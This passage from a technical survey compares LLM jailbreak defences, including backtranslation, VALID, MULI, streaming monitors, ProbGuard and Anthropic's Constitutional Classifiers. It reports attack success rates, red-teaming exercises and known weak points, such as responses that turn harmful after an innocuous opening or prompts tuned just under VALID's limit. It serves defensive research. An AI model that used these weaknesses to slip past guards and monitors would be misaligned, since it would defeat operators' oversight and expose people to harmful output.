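The 94% figure is for prompts that the attacker prepared against the unguarded model. Wang and colleagues repeated the test with an attacker who could query the guarded system and refine the prompts using its responses. The attack was automated, needed no access to the model's internals and could try up to 60 prompts for each of the 50 harmful requests. Backtranslation stopped only 56% of these attacks on Vicuna, so the number of successful attacks rose from 3 to 22.

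The table shows the percentage of attacks stopped on all three models in the test. The last column is for a defence that paraphrases the user's prompt before the model answers it:

| Guarded model | No defence | Backtranslation, attack prepared without it | Backtranslation, attack prepared against it | Paraphrasing, attack prepared against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 8 | 94 | 56 | 4 |
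| GPT-3.5 | 36 | 88 | 76 | 64 |
| Llama 2 13B | 64 | 98 | 94 | 54 |

Backtranslation performed much better than paraphrasing, perhaps because it works from the response. Its results were worst on Vicuna, because the guard relies on the model's safety training and Vicuna's was the weakest of the three.

All these figures may overstate how well the defence works. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of each response from 1 to 10, and any score below 10 counted as a successful defence. Wang and colleagues also couldn't test the guarded system against their two strongest kinds of attack, which use the model's gradients and its token probabilities, because a system with several stages has no single output probability for such attacks to use.

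The models in that test are now obsolete. A later comparison by Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing*, covers two newer ones. The researchers applied seven attack methods to 520 harmful requests and averaged the percentage of attacks that each defence stopped:

| Defence | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
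|---|---|---|
| None | 31.0 | 12.3 |
| Backtranslation | 85.5 | 75.1 |
| The guarded model judges its own response | 80.1 | 93.6 |
| SafeProbing | 95.1 | 98.2 |

Zhao and colleagues' SafeProbing method interrupts the response at intervals and measures the probability that a fine-tuned copy of the model assigns to the words "illegal and unethical" as a description of the text so far.

Backtranslation still gave substantial protection, though it stopped only 66.9% of attacks on Qwen and 59.4% on Mistral when the most effective attack method was used. On Mistral it did much worse than having the model judge its own response. In the 2024 test, however, backtranslation had stopped 94% of the attacks prepared against unguarded Vicuna, compared with 32% for self-judgement. Which works better therefore depends on whether the guarded model is better at refusing requests or at recognising harm.

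Without a defence, Mistral resisted only 44.4% of the 520 requests in their original plain wording. Backtranslation raised this to 91.3%, which shows that backtranslation can help even when the request is not disguised. One likely reason is the instruction to infer the most harmful version, which can make the inferred request blunter than the original.

These averages don't replace the 56% figure, because prepared prompts are an easier test than an attacker who refines prompts against the guarded system.

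Backtranslation roughly doubled Vicuna's average response time on harmless prompts, from 41.6 seconds to 86.9 seconds. Most of the extra time went on answering the inferred request in full. Since refusals usually start with a recognisable phrase, Wang and colleagues also tried stopping that answer after 20 tokens. This cut the average time to 49.9 seconds, and the guard stopped 96% of one set of attacks instead of 98%.

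### Likelihood ratios for off-topic text

Tests like these can't rule out an attack that nobody has tried yet. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, wanted a guarantee for every possible prompt. To get it, they narrowed the task from preventing harm to keeping a chatbot on its topic. In their example, a health service's chatbot should answer health questions and never help with tax fraud.

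Emde and colleagues borrowed the score from out-of-distribution detection, which aims to recognise inputs that differ from a model's training data. Some detection methods use a classifier's confidence or the distance between internal representations. Others use a likelihood ratio, which compares the probability of a text under a model of the permitted domain with its probability under a model of other text. They trace this likelihood-ratio approach back to Neyman and Pearson.

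A single model of permitted text isn't enough because, as with perplexity filters, the improbable text isn't always the text to block. Suppose a model trained only on medical text gives an average probability of 0.02 to each token of a technical medical answer and 0.05 to each token of a bland paragraph about holidays. Judged by that model alone, the holiday paragraph looks more medical. A general model might give 0.02 to each token of the medical answer and 0.30 to each token of the holiday paragraph. The per-token ratio of the general model's probability to the medical model's is then 1 for the medical answer and 6 for the holiday paragraph, which correctly marks the holiday paragraph as off-topic.

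*SCOPE* (2026) sets a rejection threshold from in-domain examples, then accumulates the resulting decisions across many requests. It detects broad changes of topic most reliably. An operator can use it to tell when a service is receiving off-topic traffic, but it does not limit what an individual prompt can elicit.

### VALID step by step

VALID (Verified Adversarial LLM Output via Iterative Dismissal) uses the guarded model, $L$, and a much smaller domain model, $G$, which Emde and colleagues train from scratch on permitted text only. The domain model never processes the user's prompt. The operator chooses a limit $k$, in bits per token, and a maximum number of tries, $T$.

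1. The guarded model writes a response $y$ to the prompt $x$. Let $N$ be the number of tokens in $y$.
2. The guard computes $L(y \mid x)$, the probability of the response given the prompt, and $G(y)$, its probability under the domain model.
3. It returns the response if

$$\frac{1}{N} \log_2 \frac{L(y \mid x)}{G(y)} \le k$$

4. Otherwise it discards the response and the guarded model writes another. After $T$ rejections, the user gets the message "Abstained".

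The ratio is borrowed, and the procedure of drawing and rejecting responses comes from work by Nikhil Vyas, Sham Kakade and Boaz Barak (2023) on stopping generative models from reproducing copyrighted text.

Dividing by $N$ is necessary because the logarithm of the ratio grows with the length of the response. Suppose the guarded model gives each token of a response a probability of 0.1, and the domain model gives each token 0.05 if the response is on topic and 0.01 if it is off topic. The ratio per token is then 2 (1 bit) for on-topic text and 10 (3.32 bits) for off-topic text. An on-topic response of 40 tokens totals 40 bits, while an off-topic response of ten tokens totals only 33.2, so a limit between these totals would reject the on-topic response and accept the off-topic one. A limit of 2 bits per token accepts on-topic responses and rejects off-topic ones at any length.

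### Why no prompt can exceed the bound

Let $M(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the whole system, guard included, returns the exact response $y$ to the prompt $x$. Emde and colleagues prove that for every prompt

$$M(y \mid x) \le 2^{kN} \cdot T \cdot G(y)$$

The proof takes any response $y$ and any prompt $x$ and considers two cases.

If $L(y \mid x)$ is greater than $2^{kN} G(y)$, the response fails the test in step 3 every time the guarded model generates it, so the system never returns it and $M(y \mid x)$ is zero.

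A response $y$ passes if $L(y \mid x)$ is at most $2^{kN} G(y)$. On each try, the system can return $y$ only if the guarded model writes it, which has probability $L(y \mid x)$. There are at most $T$ tries, so the probability that the system returns $y$ is at most $T \cdot L(y \mid x)$, which is at most $T \cdot 2^{kN} G(y)$.

The bound therefore holds in both cases. Its right-hand side contains no $x$, so an attacker can't raise it by changing the prompt. The proof assumes that $L(y \mid x)$ is the true probability that the guarded model writes the response, so an operator who changes the sampling settings, such as the temperature, has to compute the score under the new settings.

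Here is the calculation for two responses of ten tokens each, with $k = 2$ and one try:

| | Off-topic response | On-topic response |
|---|---|---|
| Probability per token, guarded model | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Probability per token, domain model | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Log-ratio per token | 3.32 bits | 1 bit |
| Decision | Reject | Return |
| $G(y)$ | $10^{-20}$ | $9.8 \times 10^{-14}$ |
| Bound, $2^{20} \times G(y)$ | about $10^{-14}$ | about $10^{-7}$ |

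With the current prompt, the guarded model writes the off-topic response with a probability of $10^{-10}$, and the guard rejects it every time. To get it past the guard, an attacker would need a prompt that lowers the response's average probability per token from 0.1 to at most 0.04. The system could then return it at most about once in 100 trillion requests.

This reverses the usual aim of a jailbreak, which is to make the forbidden response as likely as possible. Emde and colleagues illustrate it with the sentence "The cow drinks milk". A prompt that tells the model to repeat the sentence makes it very probable, so that prompt is the most likely to trigger a rejection. A vague question about which animal drinks milk may get the sentence past the guard, but the model will seldom answer with exactly those words.

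An attacker's best strategy is to find a prompt that brings the probability just below the limit. That is difficult in practice, because the attacker sees only whether the system answers and doesn't normally have the domain model. But the bound would still hold even if the operator published both models.

The limit can also make the guard reject permitted answers. If the guarded model were very sure of the on-topic response, giving each token a probability of 0.5, the ratio would again be ten per token and the guard would reject it. This may be why Emde and colleagues trained the medical domain model partly on the guarded model's own answers, which brings the two models' probabilities closer.

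### Shakespeare, computer news and medicine

Emde and colleagues tested VALID on three domains:

| Permitted domain | Guarded model | Size of the domain model | Off-topic text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shakespeare's plays | Gemma 2 2B | 33.7 million parameters | Film reviews, a language-reasoning dataset and Bible text |
| Computer-science news | Gemma 2 2B | 109.3 million | Other news categories and the texts above |
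| Medical questions | Llama 3 8B | 184 million | Questions and answers on non-medical subjects |

When $k$ was set so that VALID would reject 10% of the permitted texts, the bound was below $10^{-10}$ for 95% of the off-topic texts in each of the three domains.

This is weaker than it sounds, because the responses in the first two experiments were 128 tokens long and any particular text of that length has a tiny probability. Even if a model gave every token a probability of 0.5, the whole text would have a probability of about $3 \times 10^{-39}$. The bound adds protection against a prompt that makes a particular text nearly certain, for instance by telling the model to repeat it.

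Emde and colleagues therefore also divided the guarded model's probability for each off-topic text by VALID's bound. In the medical experiment, the median ratio was about $10^{24}$, and 99% of the ratios were above $10^{6}$. The medians for Shakespeare and computer news were higher. These ratios understate the improvement because they use the guarded model's probability after an ordinary prompt, and an attacker could find a prompt that makes the text more probable.

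When used only to detect off-topic text on the medical data, VALID performed best with a limit of $k = 5.35$, rejecting 99% of the off-topic answers and 1% of the medical ones. A lower $k$ gives a tighter bound but rejects more permitted answers.

An operator would normally start from the risk the service can tolerate. A system that handles ten requests a second receives about 315 million a year. The bound has to be around $10^{-9}$ for a given forbidden response to appear at most about once a year, even if every request were a perfect attack. Emde and colleagues call a system certified at a given level if the bound for every response in the off-topic test set is at or below that level.

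They then measured how much usefulness remains at each level. On PubMedQA, a benchmark of medical research questions, an item counted as correct only if the guarded model chose the right label and VALID accepted the reference answer. MMLU-Med consists of medical and related questions from a general-knowledge benchmark, with the same scoring:

| Bound on the worst off-topic response | PubMedQA | MMLU-Med |
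|---|---|---|
| No guard | 73.4% | not given |
| 1 | not given | 37.1% |
| $10^{-5}$ | 66.7% | not given |
| $10^{-10}$ | 47.7% | 14.1% |

At $10^{-5}$ the loss on PubMedQA is modest, but the operator in the example could see the worst response as often as every three hours under constant attack. The stricter level of $10^{-10}$ is closer to what that operator needs, but it loses a third of the correct answers.

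The MMLU-Med results are much worse. Even with a bound of 1, which guarantees nothing about the worst response because no probability exceeds 1, the score falls to 37.1%. With a looser limit it was at least 65%. The domain model was trained on PubMedQA, so questions in a different style register as partly off-topic. Emde and colleagues think that training it on similar questions would help. Until someone tests that, the PubMedQA results apply only to a service whose users write much like the training data.

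Allowing five tries instead of one roughly halved the share of permitted requests that ended in a refusal. It also makes the bound five times as high, which hardly matters on this scale. If rejections were independent across tries, five tries would have reduced a refusal rate of 10% to 0.001%. The much smaller reduction suggests that VALID rejects nearly every answer to certain permitted questions.

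In the medical experiment, a domain model with 60 million parameters did about as well on the ratios as one with 184 million, and only a version with 27 million was clearly worse. But a domain model can't just replace the guarded model. On a toy sorting task, a small model trained only on permitted examples produced valid answers 60% to 67% of the time, compared with 91% to 93% for the general model.

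### One response or all bad responses

The bound applies to one exact string of tokens. A vast number of wordings would satisfy a user who wants help with tax fraud, and the probability of getting one of them is the sum of their separate probabilities. If there were $10^{12}$ suitable responses of ten tokens, each with a bound of $10^{-14}$, the bound on getting any of them would be 1%. With $10^{14}$ responses, the bound would be 100% and would guarantee nothing.

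Emde and colleagues acknowledge that they can't compute this sum, because nobody can list all the forbidden responses. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about $10^{45}$ strings of ten tokens alone. Their certificate therefore covers the worst single response in a finite test set.

In another experiment, as well as scoring texts from datasets, they had the guarded medical model write its own answers to off-topic questions and computed the same ratios. With one try, a response passes the guard if its ratio is below 1. When VALID rejected 10% of permitted answers, the median ratio was $10^{33}$, but the lowest tenth of the ratios were at or below $10^{-8}$, so at least a tenth of the off-topic answers passed. When it rejected only 1% of permitted answers, the median was $10^{-10}$, so more than half of the off-topic answers passed. These results don't violate the theorem, because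 each answer was one of countless possible ones and the chance of getting those exact words again is tiny.

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) addresses the total probability of harmful output for a given prompt. This probability can't be computed exactly, and ordinary sampling usually gives a lower bound of zero because harmful outputs are too rare to appear in the sample. The paper's method steers generation towards harmful outputs to raise the lower bound. This can prove that a model is unsafe to at least a certain degree, but an operator would need an upper bound to prove that it is safe.

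Other certificates put an upper bound on total risk, but under assumptions that VALID avoids. *C-SafeGen* (2026) gives a high-confidence upper bound on the risk of a particular generation set-up. It defines risk by the scores of a guard model, so harm that the guard fails to recognise doesn't count. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) certifies how often a guard misses attacks, provided future traffic comes from the same distribution as the calibration data. That certificate can become invalid if the mix of attacks changes, and it doesn't cover adaptive attackers. VALID's bound covers all attackers but only one response at a time. None of the three methods puts an upper bound on the total probability of harm under every possible prompt.

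### Missing context and harm within the domain

Keeping the prompt from the domain model makes the bound possible, but the model's score then can't reflect what a response refers to. Emde and colleagues give the example of a tax chatbot. "Once a year" is a good answer to a question about how often to file a tax report and a terrible one to a question about how often to shower, but the domain model gives it the same probability both times. They suggest training the guarded model to repeat the subject of the question in its answer. A classifier that scores the prompt and response together avoids the problem, but an attacker can influence its score through the prompt.

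The bound is also looser for short answers. In the worked example, each extra off-topic token makes the bound 25 times tighter, so a three-token response has a bound of only about 1 in 16,000. In the medical experiment, the researchers removed ambiguous answers such as "10 million people every year" and focused on responses of at least ten tokens. They argue that current models rarely write anything shorter.

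VALID's most important limit for safety is that it tests only whether a response is on topic. Dangerous advice about drug doses is still medical language, so a small medical model may assign it a high probability. Emde and colleagues warn that their domain models might not distinguish between similar sentences with opposite meanings. Deleting "never" from a warning about mixing two drugs reverses the advice but hardly changes the average probability per token. Emde and colleagues conclude that VALID can probably stop a model from responding on other subjects but can't align it.

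One of the motivating cases for VALID is a supermarket's meal planner that suggested toxic recipes when users entered toxic ingredients. A domain model trained on cookbooks would assign a low probability to a cleaning product in a list of ingredients. But the rest of the recipe would look normal, and VALID averages over the whole response, so the recipe might still pass. A perplexity filter that scores whole prompts has the same weakness.

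VALID adds little computation if it accepts the first response, because the guarded model already produces its token probabilities while writing and the domain model is small. Training the medical domain model took about two hours on eight GPUs. But VALID can only check a complete response, and after every rejection the guarded model has to write another one from the start.

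## Predicting from the first words whether a response will turn harmful

Backtranslation and VALID check a response only after it is complete, which is too late for a chat service that shows text as the model generates it. An earlier decision also saves the operator the cost of generating text that the guard would withhold.

Early prediction is difficult because a response's opening doesn't determine its ending. *FreoStream* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a guard that stops a response at the word "overdose" although the text is about preventing overdoses. *From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) describes the reverse, a response that begins by warning that poaching is illegal and then, after the word "However", gives a guide for people who want to do it anyway. Because the guarded model draws its tokens at random, it can also continue the same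 opening safely one time and harmfully the next.

The most a guard can estimate at this stage is a probability. For a prompt $x$ and the first $k$ tokens of the response, the risk is

$$C_k = p(\text{complete response is unsafe} \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_k)$$

Suppose 100 responses each have a 25% chance of turning harmful after their first ten tokens. Blocking them all would stop about 25 harmful responses and 75 harmless ones, and letting them all continue would allow both. No guard can separate the two groups at that point, because the model hasn't yet sampled the tokens that determine which responses turn harmful.

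### Signals in the first token

The probability that the guarded model refuses a prompt is a simple indicator of risk. A model that answers a harmful prompt once may refuse it on other attempts. In *Toxicity Detection for Free*, Hu, Piet and colleagues (2024) estimated this probability by generating 100 responses to each prompt with Llama 2 and counting those that began with a refusal phrase. On 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, the best threshold for this probability classified about 80% correctly.

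At a false-positive rate of 1%, however, the method detected nothing. Hu and colleagues think the model refused some harmless prompts all 100 times, so the threshold could not be raised high enough to exclude them. A harmless prompt that the model refuses 98% of the time has a 13% chance of being refused 100 times in a row. Generating 100 responses to every prompt would also be far too slow.

The probabilities of the first token avoid both problems, because the model computes them exactly in a single pass. *SDialog* (2025) reports that Llama 3 8B gave the opening word "I", as in "I can't help with that", an average probability of 0.95 on harmful requests. On harmless requests, the most likely opening word was "Here", with an average probability of 0.26. In Hu and colleagues' small test, the logit of "I" alone detected 31% of the harmful prompts at a false-positive rate of 1%.

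A response's first word alone is an unreliable sign of refusal. *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (2026) examines requests that a model refused when they were stated plainly but answered when a jailbreak disguised them. In about 10% of these cases, the refusal and the answer began with the same word.

Hu and colleagues' detector, MULI, therefore uses the whole distribution. It converts the probability $p_t$ of every token in the vocabulary into log-odds, standardises them and adds them up with learned weights:

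$$s(x) = b + \sum_t w_t \,\text{Norm}\!\left(\ln \frac{p_t}{1 - p_t}\right)$$

A penalty during training pushes most of the weights to zero. On ToxicChat, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, MULI detected 42.5% of the harmful prompts, compared with 6.1% for OpenAI's moderation service and 5.3% for Llama Guard. On a second collection of real prompts, it detected 66.9%, only slightly more than OpenAI's 63.7%. MULI's training prompts came from the same collections, which helps it in this comparison. The figures are also rough, since a 0.1% false-positive rate on ToxicChat is only about five of the 4,721 harmless test prompts.

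MULI adds almost no computation and gives its result before the user sees any of the response. But it relies on the guarded model's safety training, so it probably works less well on a model that has had little. Two related detectors use slightly different probabilities. *Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the probabilities of the first few response tokens, and *SelfGrader* (2026) has a separate guard model grade the prompt with a number and uses the logits of the number tokens.

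### Asking the model whether a statement is true

Another signal is the model's own assessment of an answer. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) had Anthropic models of up to 52 billion parameters answer questions and then judge whether a proposed answer was true or false. P(True), the probability the model gives to "True", was well calibrated when the prompt included worked examples and less so without them. Showing the model several of its own answers before it judged one of them also helped. Models tended to overrate their own answers.

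P(True) was designed for factual correctness, and it predicts harm poorly. *ProbGuard* (Huang, Yao et al., 2026) compared it with the share of sampled continuations that were unsafe, across three guarded models and three datasets. Its Brier score averaged 0.276, whereas a guard that always answered 0.5 would have scored no worse than 0.25.

Kadavath and colleagues trained models to predict, before answering a question, the probability that they would get it right. The true probability was taken to be the share of correct answers among many sampled ones. The models predicted it well for the kinds of question in their training data but were poorly calibrated on new kinds. ProbGuard applies much the same method to safety.

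### Monitors that judge the words so far

A streaming monitor updates its score as the response grows. An ordinary guard works badly when run after every token. Li and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter classifier on complete responses, and it wrongly flagged 7% of harmless responses when run on the full text but 37% when run after every token. The classifier had never trained on unfinished text, and every extra check adds another chance of a false alarm.

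The monitor SCM learns from labels on individual words. Its developers reduced the labeling work by having a language model mark the harmful sentences in each response, then counting every noun, verb and adjective in those sentences as harmful. SCM stops a response once $k$ tokens have scored above a threshold. Raising $k$ from 1 to 10 increased precision from about 0.84 to 0.98 and reduced recall from about 0.99 to 0.91. With $k$ chosen on validation data, the largest version caught 97% of harmful responses and flagged 2% of harmless ones. On average, SCM needed only the first 18% of a response.

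Some of this speed may come from reacting to keywords. In *NExT-Guard*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had people mark the first unsafe token in 300 responses. SCM and the streaming version of Qwen3Guard tended to stop responses before that token. Stopping early does no damage when the response is about to turn harmful, but a monitor that reacts to keywords will also stop harmless responses. Fang and colleagues ran the test to promote a rival monitor, which stopped closer to the marked tokens.

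The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes a more careful way to label tokens. Several language models continue each opening of a harmful response, and the opening is a candidate for where the harm starts if at least 85% of the completed responses are unsafe or controversial. Some models continue even an innocent opening harmfully, so another model must also judge the opening unsafe on its own. The final label therefore marks harm that has already appeared rather than harm that is likely to follow.

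The streaming version raises an alarm only after two flagged tokens in a row. The largest model averaged an F1 of 81.1% on English responses, compared with 83.9% for the version that waits for the complete text. In 86% of 813 test responses, the first alarm came in the sentence where human annotators had marked the start of harm. This seems to conflict with Fang and colleagues' result, but the right sentence is easier to identify than the exact token.

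In *ADTGuard*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) train a monitor using only response-level labels. They first label every token of a harmful response as unsafe, which is wrong for its harmless opening. In later rounds of training, they shift the labels towards the places where the monitor's score rose in the previous round.

Other designs reduce false alarms by gathering more evidence before they stop a response:

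- *SentGuard* (2026) checks whole sentences. It holds each sentence back until it passes, while the guarded model writes the next one.
- *PGuard* (2026) describes a cascade that scores every token and sends flagged content to a slower guard that reasons.
- FreoStream responds to an alarm by predicting a summary of the rest of the response and reasoning about the whole. It blocks only if this second check also finds harm.

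Wang and colleagues tested the safeguard on GPT-4o with and without the second check. Adding the check reduced average over-refusal on four sets of harmless but sensitive prompts from 28.7% to 7.2%. The average success rate of four jailbreak methods rose only from 12.0% to 12.5%.

### Judging drafts from a small model

An operator can also predict whether a response will be harmful before the guarded model starts writing. In *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues, 2026), a very small model (125 or 135 million parameters) writes 20 draft responses to the prompt, and Llama Guard 2 checks each one. If it judges more than 15% of them unsafe (at least four of the 20), the prompt never reaches the guarded model.

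This works because jailbreaks written for large models often affect small ones too, while ordinary prompts almost never lead to unsafe drafts. But a jailbreak has to affect the small model fairly strongly to be blocked reliably. If the drafts were independent, the safeguard would block a prompt 89% of the time when each draft had a 30% chance of being unsafe, but only 13% of the time when that chance was 10%.

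The drafts missed 32% fewer attacks on average than Llama Guard 2 did when it checked only the prompt. The reduction was 57% for the automated attack that Zou and colleagues published in 2023, but only 8% for AutoDAN, whose prompts transferred less well to small models. The drafts also did 17% better on average than Llama Guard 2 did when it checked the guarded model's complete response, but this average means little because the results varied so much between settings.

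The gain in speed is clearer. Rejecting an attack took 0.4 to 1.4 seconds, whereas waiting for the complete response took up to 334 seconds with the slowest guarded model. The safeguard passed 98% of harmless prompts, the same as Llama Guard 2 alone. Its 2% false-positive rate is 40 times the 0.05% flag rate of Anthropic's production classifiers. In their appendix, Cai and colleagues report a lower pass rate of 95% at a threshold of 20%, even though that threshold should be more lenient. They argue that attackers would find it hard to fool both models at once, but they didn't test this.

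### ProbGuard: learning the share of unsafe endings

The drafts come from a different model, so they show only indirectly what the guarded model would write. ProbGuard learns from the guarded model's own continuations. An earlier guard in *Predict, Don't React* (2026) already had a similar target, the expected harmfulness of the likely continuations. ProbGuard's version is the probability $C_k$ itself, and its training has five steps:

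1. A language model responds to a prompt and stops after 5 to 15 tokens.
2. From that point, it writes 16 separate continuations of up to 512 tokens each.
3. A trained judge, CalibEval, labels each completed response safe or unsafe. The unsafe share is the target.
4. For each token of the opening, ProbGuard receives the 50 likeliest candidates and their probabilities. It converts each candidate into a vector and averages the vectors, weighted by probability.
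5. ProbGuard predicts the unsafe share from the prompt and these averages, and training reduces its error.

All the sampling takes place during training. In use, ProbGuard needs one pass to estimate the risk and writes no continuations.

Suppose that 4 of the 16 continuations are unsafe. The target is $\tilde C = 4/16 = 0.25$, and for a prediction $\hat C$ the training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\left[\tilde C \ln \hat C + (1 - \tilde C) \ln (1 - \hat C)\right]$$

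The loss is 0.56 if ProbGuard predicts the target probability of 0.25, and it is higher if the prediction is too low (0.79 at 0.05) or too high (1.75 at 0.90). If the label were simply "safe", predicting zero would give the lowest loss.

The target itself is uncertain. Its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.25 \times 0.75}{16}} \approx 0.11$$

and a 95% confidence interval for the true risk runs from about 10% to 50%. Four times as many continuations would halve the standard error. Across a whole dataset the error is smaller, because many openings nearly always lead to the same outcome. Huang and colleagues compared estimates from 16 continuations with estimates from 128 and found a typical difference of 0.07. The verdict at a fixed threshold changed for 3.6% of the openings. Training on many examples also averages out much of this noise.

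It doesn't average out the judge's mistakes. On one test set, CalibEval wrongly labelled 5.8% of safe responses unsafe. At that rate, an opening that always leads to a safe response would have an average target of 0.058 instead of zero.

### How well the forecasts match

Huang and colleagues compared ProbGuard with 13 other methods after ten tokens. Here the Brier score and the calibration error measure the distance between a guard's score and the unsafe share among the sampled continuations. The table gives averages over the nine combinations of guarded model and dataset:

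| Method | Brier score | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| ProbGuard 8B | 0.029 | 0.037 |
| Qwen3Guard, streaming | 0.142 | 0.131 |
| SCM | 0.156 | 0.136 |
| P(True) | 0.276 | 0.283 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.311 | 0.318 |

ProbGuard had the lowest Brier score in all nine combinations and the lowest calibration error in eight. The comparison heavily favours it because it was trained to predict this quantity and the other guards weren't. Llama Guard 3 estimates whether a text breaks a policy, so a low score is correct for ten innocent words even if they will probably lead to harm.

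The 50 candidate tokens seem to matter less than the new target. Huang and colleagues also trained a version that receives only the tokens the model actually chose. On one dataset, its Brier score averaged 0.017 over the three guarded models, compared with 0.014 for the full version and 0.106 for Qwen3Guard's streaming version. It is unclear how much of the forecast comes from the prompt, because they did not test the prompt alone. Using 20 response tokens instead of five reduced the Brier score only from 0.0174 to 0.0157, so most of the useful information was available very early.

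### Stopping jailbreaks after ten tokens

The researchers then used the scores to stop responses. They applied six jailbreak methods to 200 harmful requests, with Qwen3-8B as the guarded model, and each guard had to decide after ten tokens:

| Guard | Successful attacks out of 1,200 | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 550 | 45.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 29 | 2.42% |
| ProbGuard 8B | 9 | 0.75% |
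| ProbGuard 0.6B | 34 | 2.83% |

Llama Guard 3 does surprisingly well given its poor calibration on the same task. A guard can overstate every risk and still stop nearly all attacks, and overstating risk carries no penalty in this test because every request was harmful. Huang and colleagues report no false-alarm rate for ProbGuard on harmless prompts. They set each guard's threshold to maximise F1 on a validation set, not to meet a limit on false alarms, and the 3,000 training prompts were all harmful. We therefore can't tell from the 0.75% figure whether ProbGuard would be usable on ordinary traffic.

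The six attacks are standard methods, and Huang and colleagues don't describe any of them as optimised against ProbGuard. An attacker who could query the guarded system might look for prompts whose responses start out harmless and turn harmful later.

Responses like that are hard for any guard that decides after ten tokens, even without an attacker. If a model rarely follows a warning about poaching with a guide to it, the risk after the warning is low, and ProbGuard would be right to let the response continue. But it would have to check again after "However". Huang and colleagues tested it only up to the 20th token, and its training target excludes harm that begins after the 512-token limit on continuations. In Li and colleagues' data, harmful words were spread roughly evenly through the responses. An operator who uses an early forecast therefore still needs to monitor the rest of the response.

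ProbGuard also needs the guarded model's token probabilities, which a developer can't supply if the provider returns only text. The version trained on the chosen tokens alone would still work in that case, but it was slightly less accurate on two of the three guarded models and lost more accuracy on Llama 3, where its calibration error was 0.041 instead of 0.028. Neither version needs the internal activations that a linear probe reads, so one trained guard can serve models with different architectures.

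## Constitutional Classifiers: judging prompt and response together in production

Researchers have tested most of the guards described so far only on benchmarks. Anthropic runs its guards, called Constitutional Classifiers, on live traffic to its Claude models. Its two papers on the classifiers report how well they held up against people paid to attack them, how much computation they need and how many ordinary requests they refuse.

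The classifiers in these papers cover only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) presented the first version in *Constitutional Classifiers*, aiming to stop universal jailbreaks rather than every harmful answer. They argue that a non-expert needs accurate, detailed help with most steps of a complex process and can't tell which answers are wrong. A jailbreak that works on only a few questions is therefore much less useful.

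### From written rules to training data

A constitution lists forbidden and permitted content in plain language. For example, the one for chemical weapons forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals and permits explanations of high-school chemistry. The permitted categories help the classifier learn not to treat chemistry itself as a sign of harm.

Some guards receive their policy at run time, but Constitutional Classifiers learn theirs from synthetic examples:

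1. A language model without refusal training writes prompts that cover the categories in the constitution.
2. The same model writes harmful and harmless responses to each prompt. Another model filters out accidental refusals.
3. Automated steps translate and paraphrase the examples or rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks, which changes the wording but not the label.
4. A model that has received descriptions of known jailbreaks generates new attacks.
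5. The developers add ordinary harmless text from contractors.

The developers cover a new threat by editing the constitution and generating new data, without collecting labels by hand. In Sharma and colleagues' tests, larger classifiers and more training data improved detection at a fixed false-positive rate, and more kinds of rewriting generally improved it too.

### The two classifiers of 2025

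The input classifier is a verdict-token guard. The output classifier is also a fine-tuned language model, but it has an extra layer that produces a score $z_t$ after every token of the response. It uses these scores to estimate $p_t$, the probability that the complete response is harmful. If $p_t$ exceeds a threshold, the system stops the response.

For a response of $T$ tokens with the label $y$ (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless), the training loss is

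$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{NTP}} + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}(y, p_t)$$

The first term is the usual next-token prediction loss, weighted by $\lambda$. It keeps the classifier competent as a language model, much as the reconstruction loss does in LLaDA-Guard. The second term is the binary cross-entropy, which penalises every $p_t$ for its distance from the label.

The obvious choice for $p_t$ is $\sigma(z_t)$, but a streaming guard can't take back a decision to stop. What matters in use is the highest score so far. Training on that maximum alone can be unstable, because only the highest-scoring token then affects the update. Sharma and colleagues therefore moved gradually from one to the other:

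$$p_t = (1-\omega)\,\sigma(z_t) + \omega \max_{s \le t} \sigma(z_s)$$

The weight $\omega$ starts at 0 and reaches 1 three-quarters of the way through training.

### Red-teaming the prototype

Anthropic recruited attackers through HackerOne, a company that runs bug-bounty programmes, and described the system's architecture to them. It invited 405 people, of whom about 183 were active, and offered up to $15,000 for a single strategy that would get answers to ten forbidden questions. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the attackers spent 4,720 hours on the task (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417).

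A language model graded each answer against a list of key facts from an unguarded model's answers. An answer counted as a success if it scored at least half as high as the unguarded model's average. None of the 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions, and nine succeeded on more than six. When answers had to match the unguarded model's level of detail, no report succeeded on more than five questions, and no attacker succeeded on more than six across all their reports. These results may overstate the danger, because the most successful reports relied mainly on weaknesses in the grading.

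Suppose an attacker gets a detailed answer to 60% of questions and needs one for each of ten steps in a process. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting all ten answers is 0.6% ($0.6^{10}$). Sharma and colleagues use a similar model that also allows for partial answers, but they call it illustrative because real steps are neither independent nor equally hard.

One reported jailbreak initially seemed universal, but it worked because a programming error let users receive up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged a response. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a later summary for general readers, says that a bug bounty on the first-generation classifiers did find one universal jailbreak.

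The prototype that these people attacked was far too strict for real use. It refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. The much lower refusal rate in the paper's abstract belongs to a later version, which Sharma and colleagues tested only with automated attacks:

| | Prototype | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Constitution | CBRN weapons | Chemical weapons only |
| Classifiers based on | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model |
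| Main test | Human attackers | Automated jailbreaks |
| Refusals on production traffic | About 44% | 0.38 percentage points more than without the guard |
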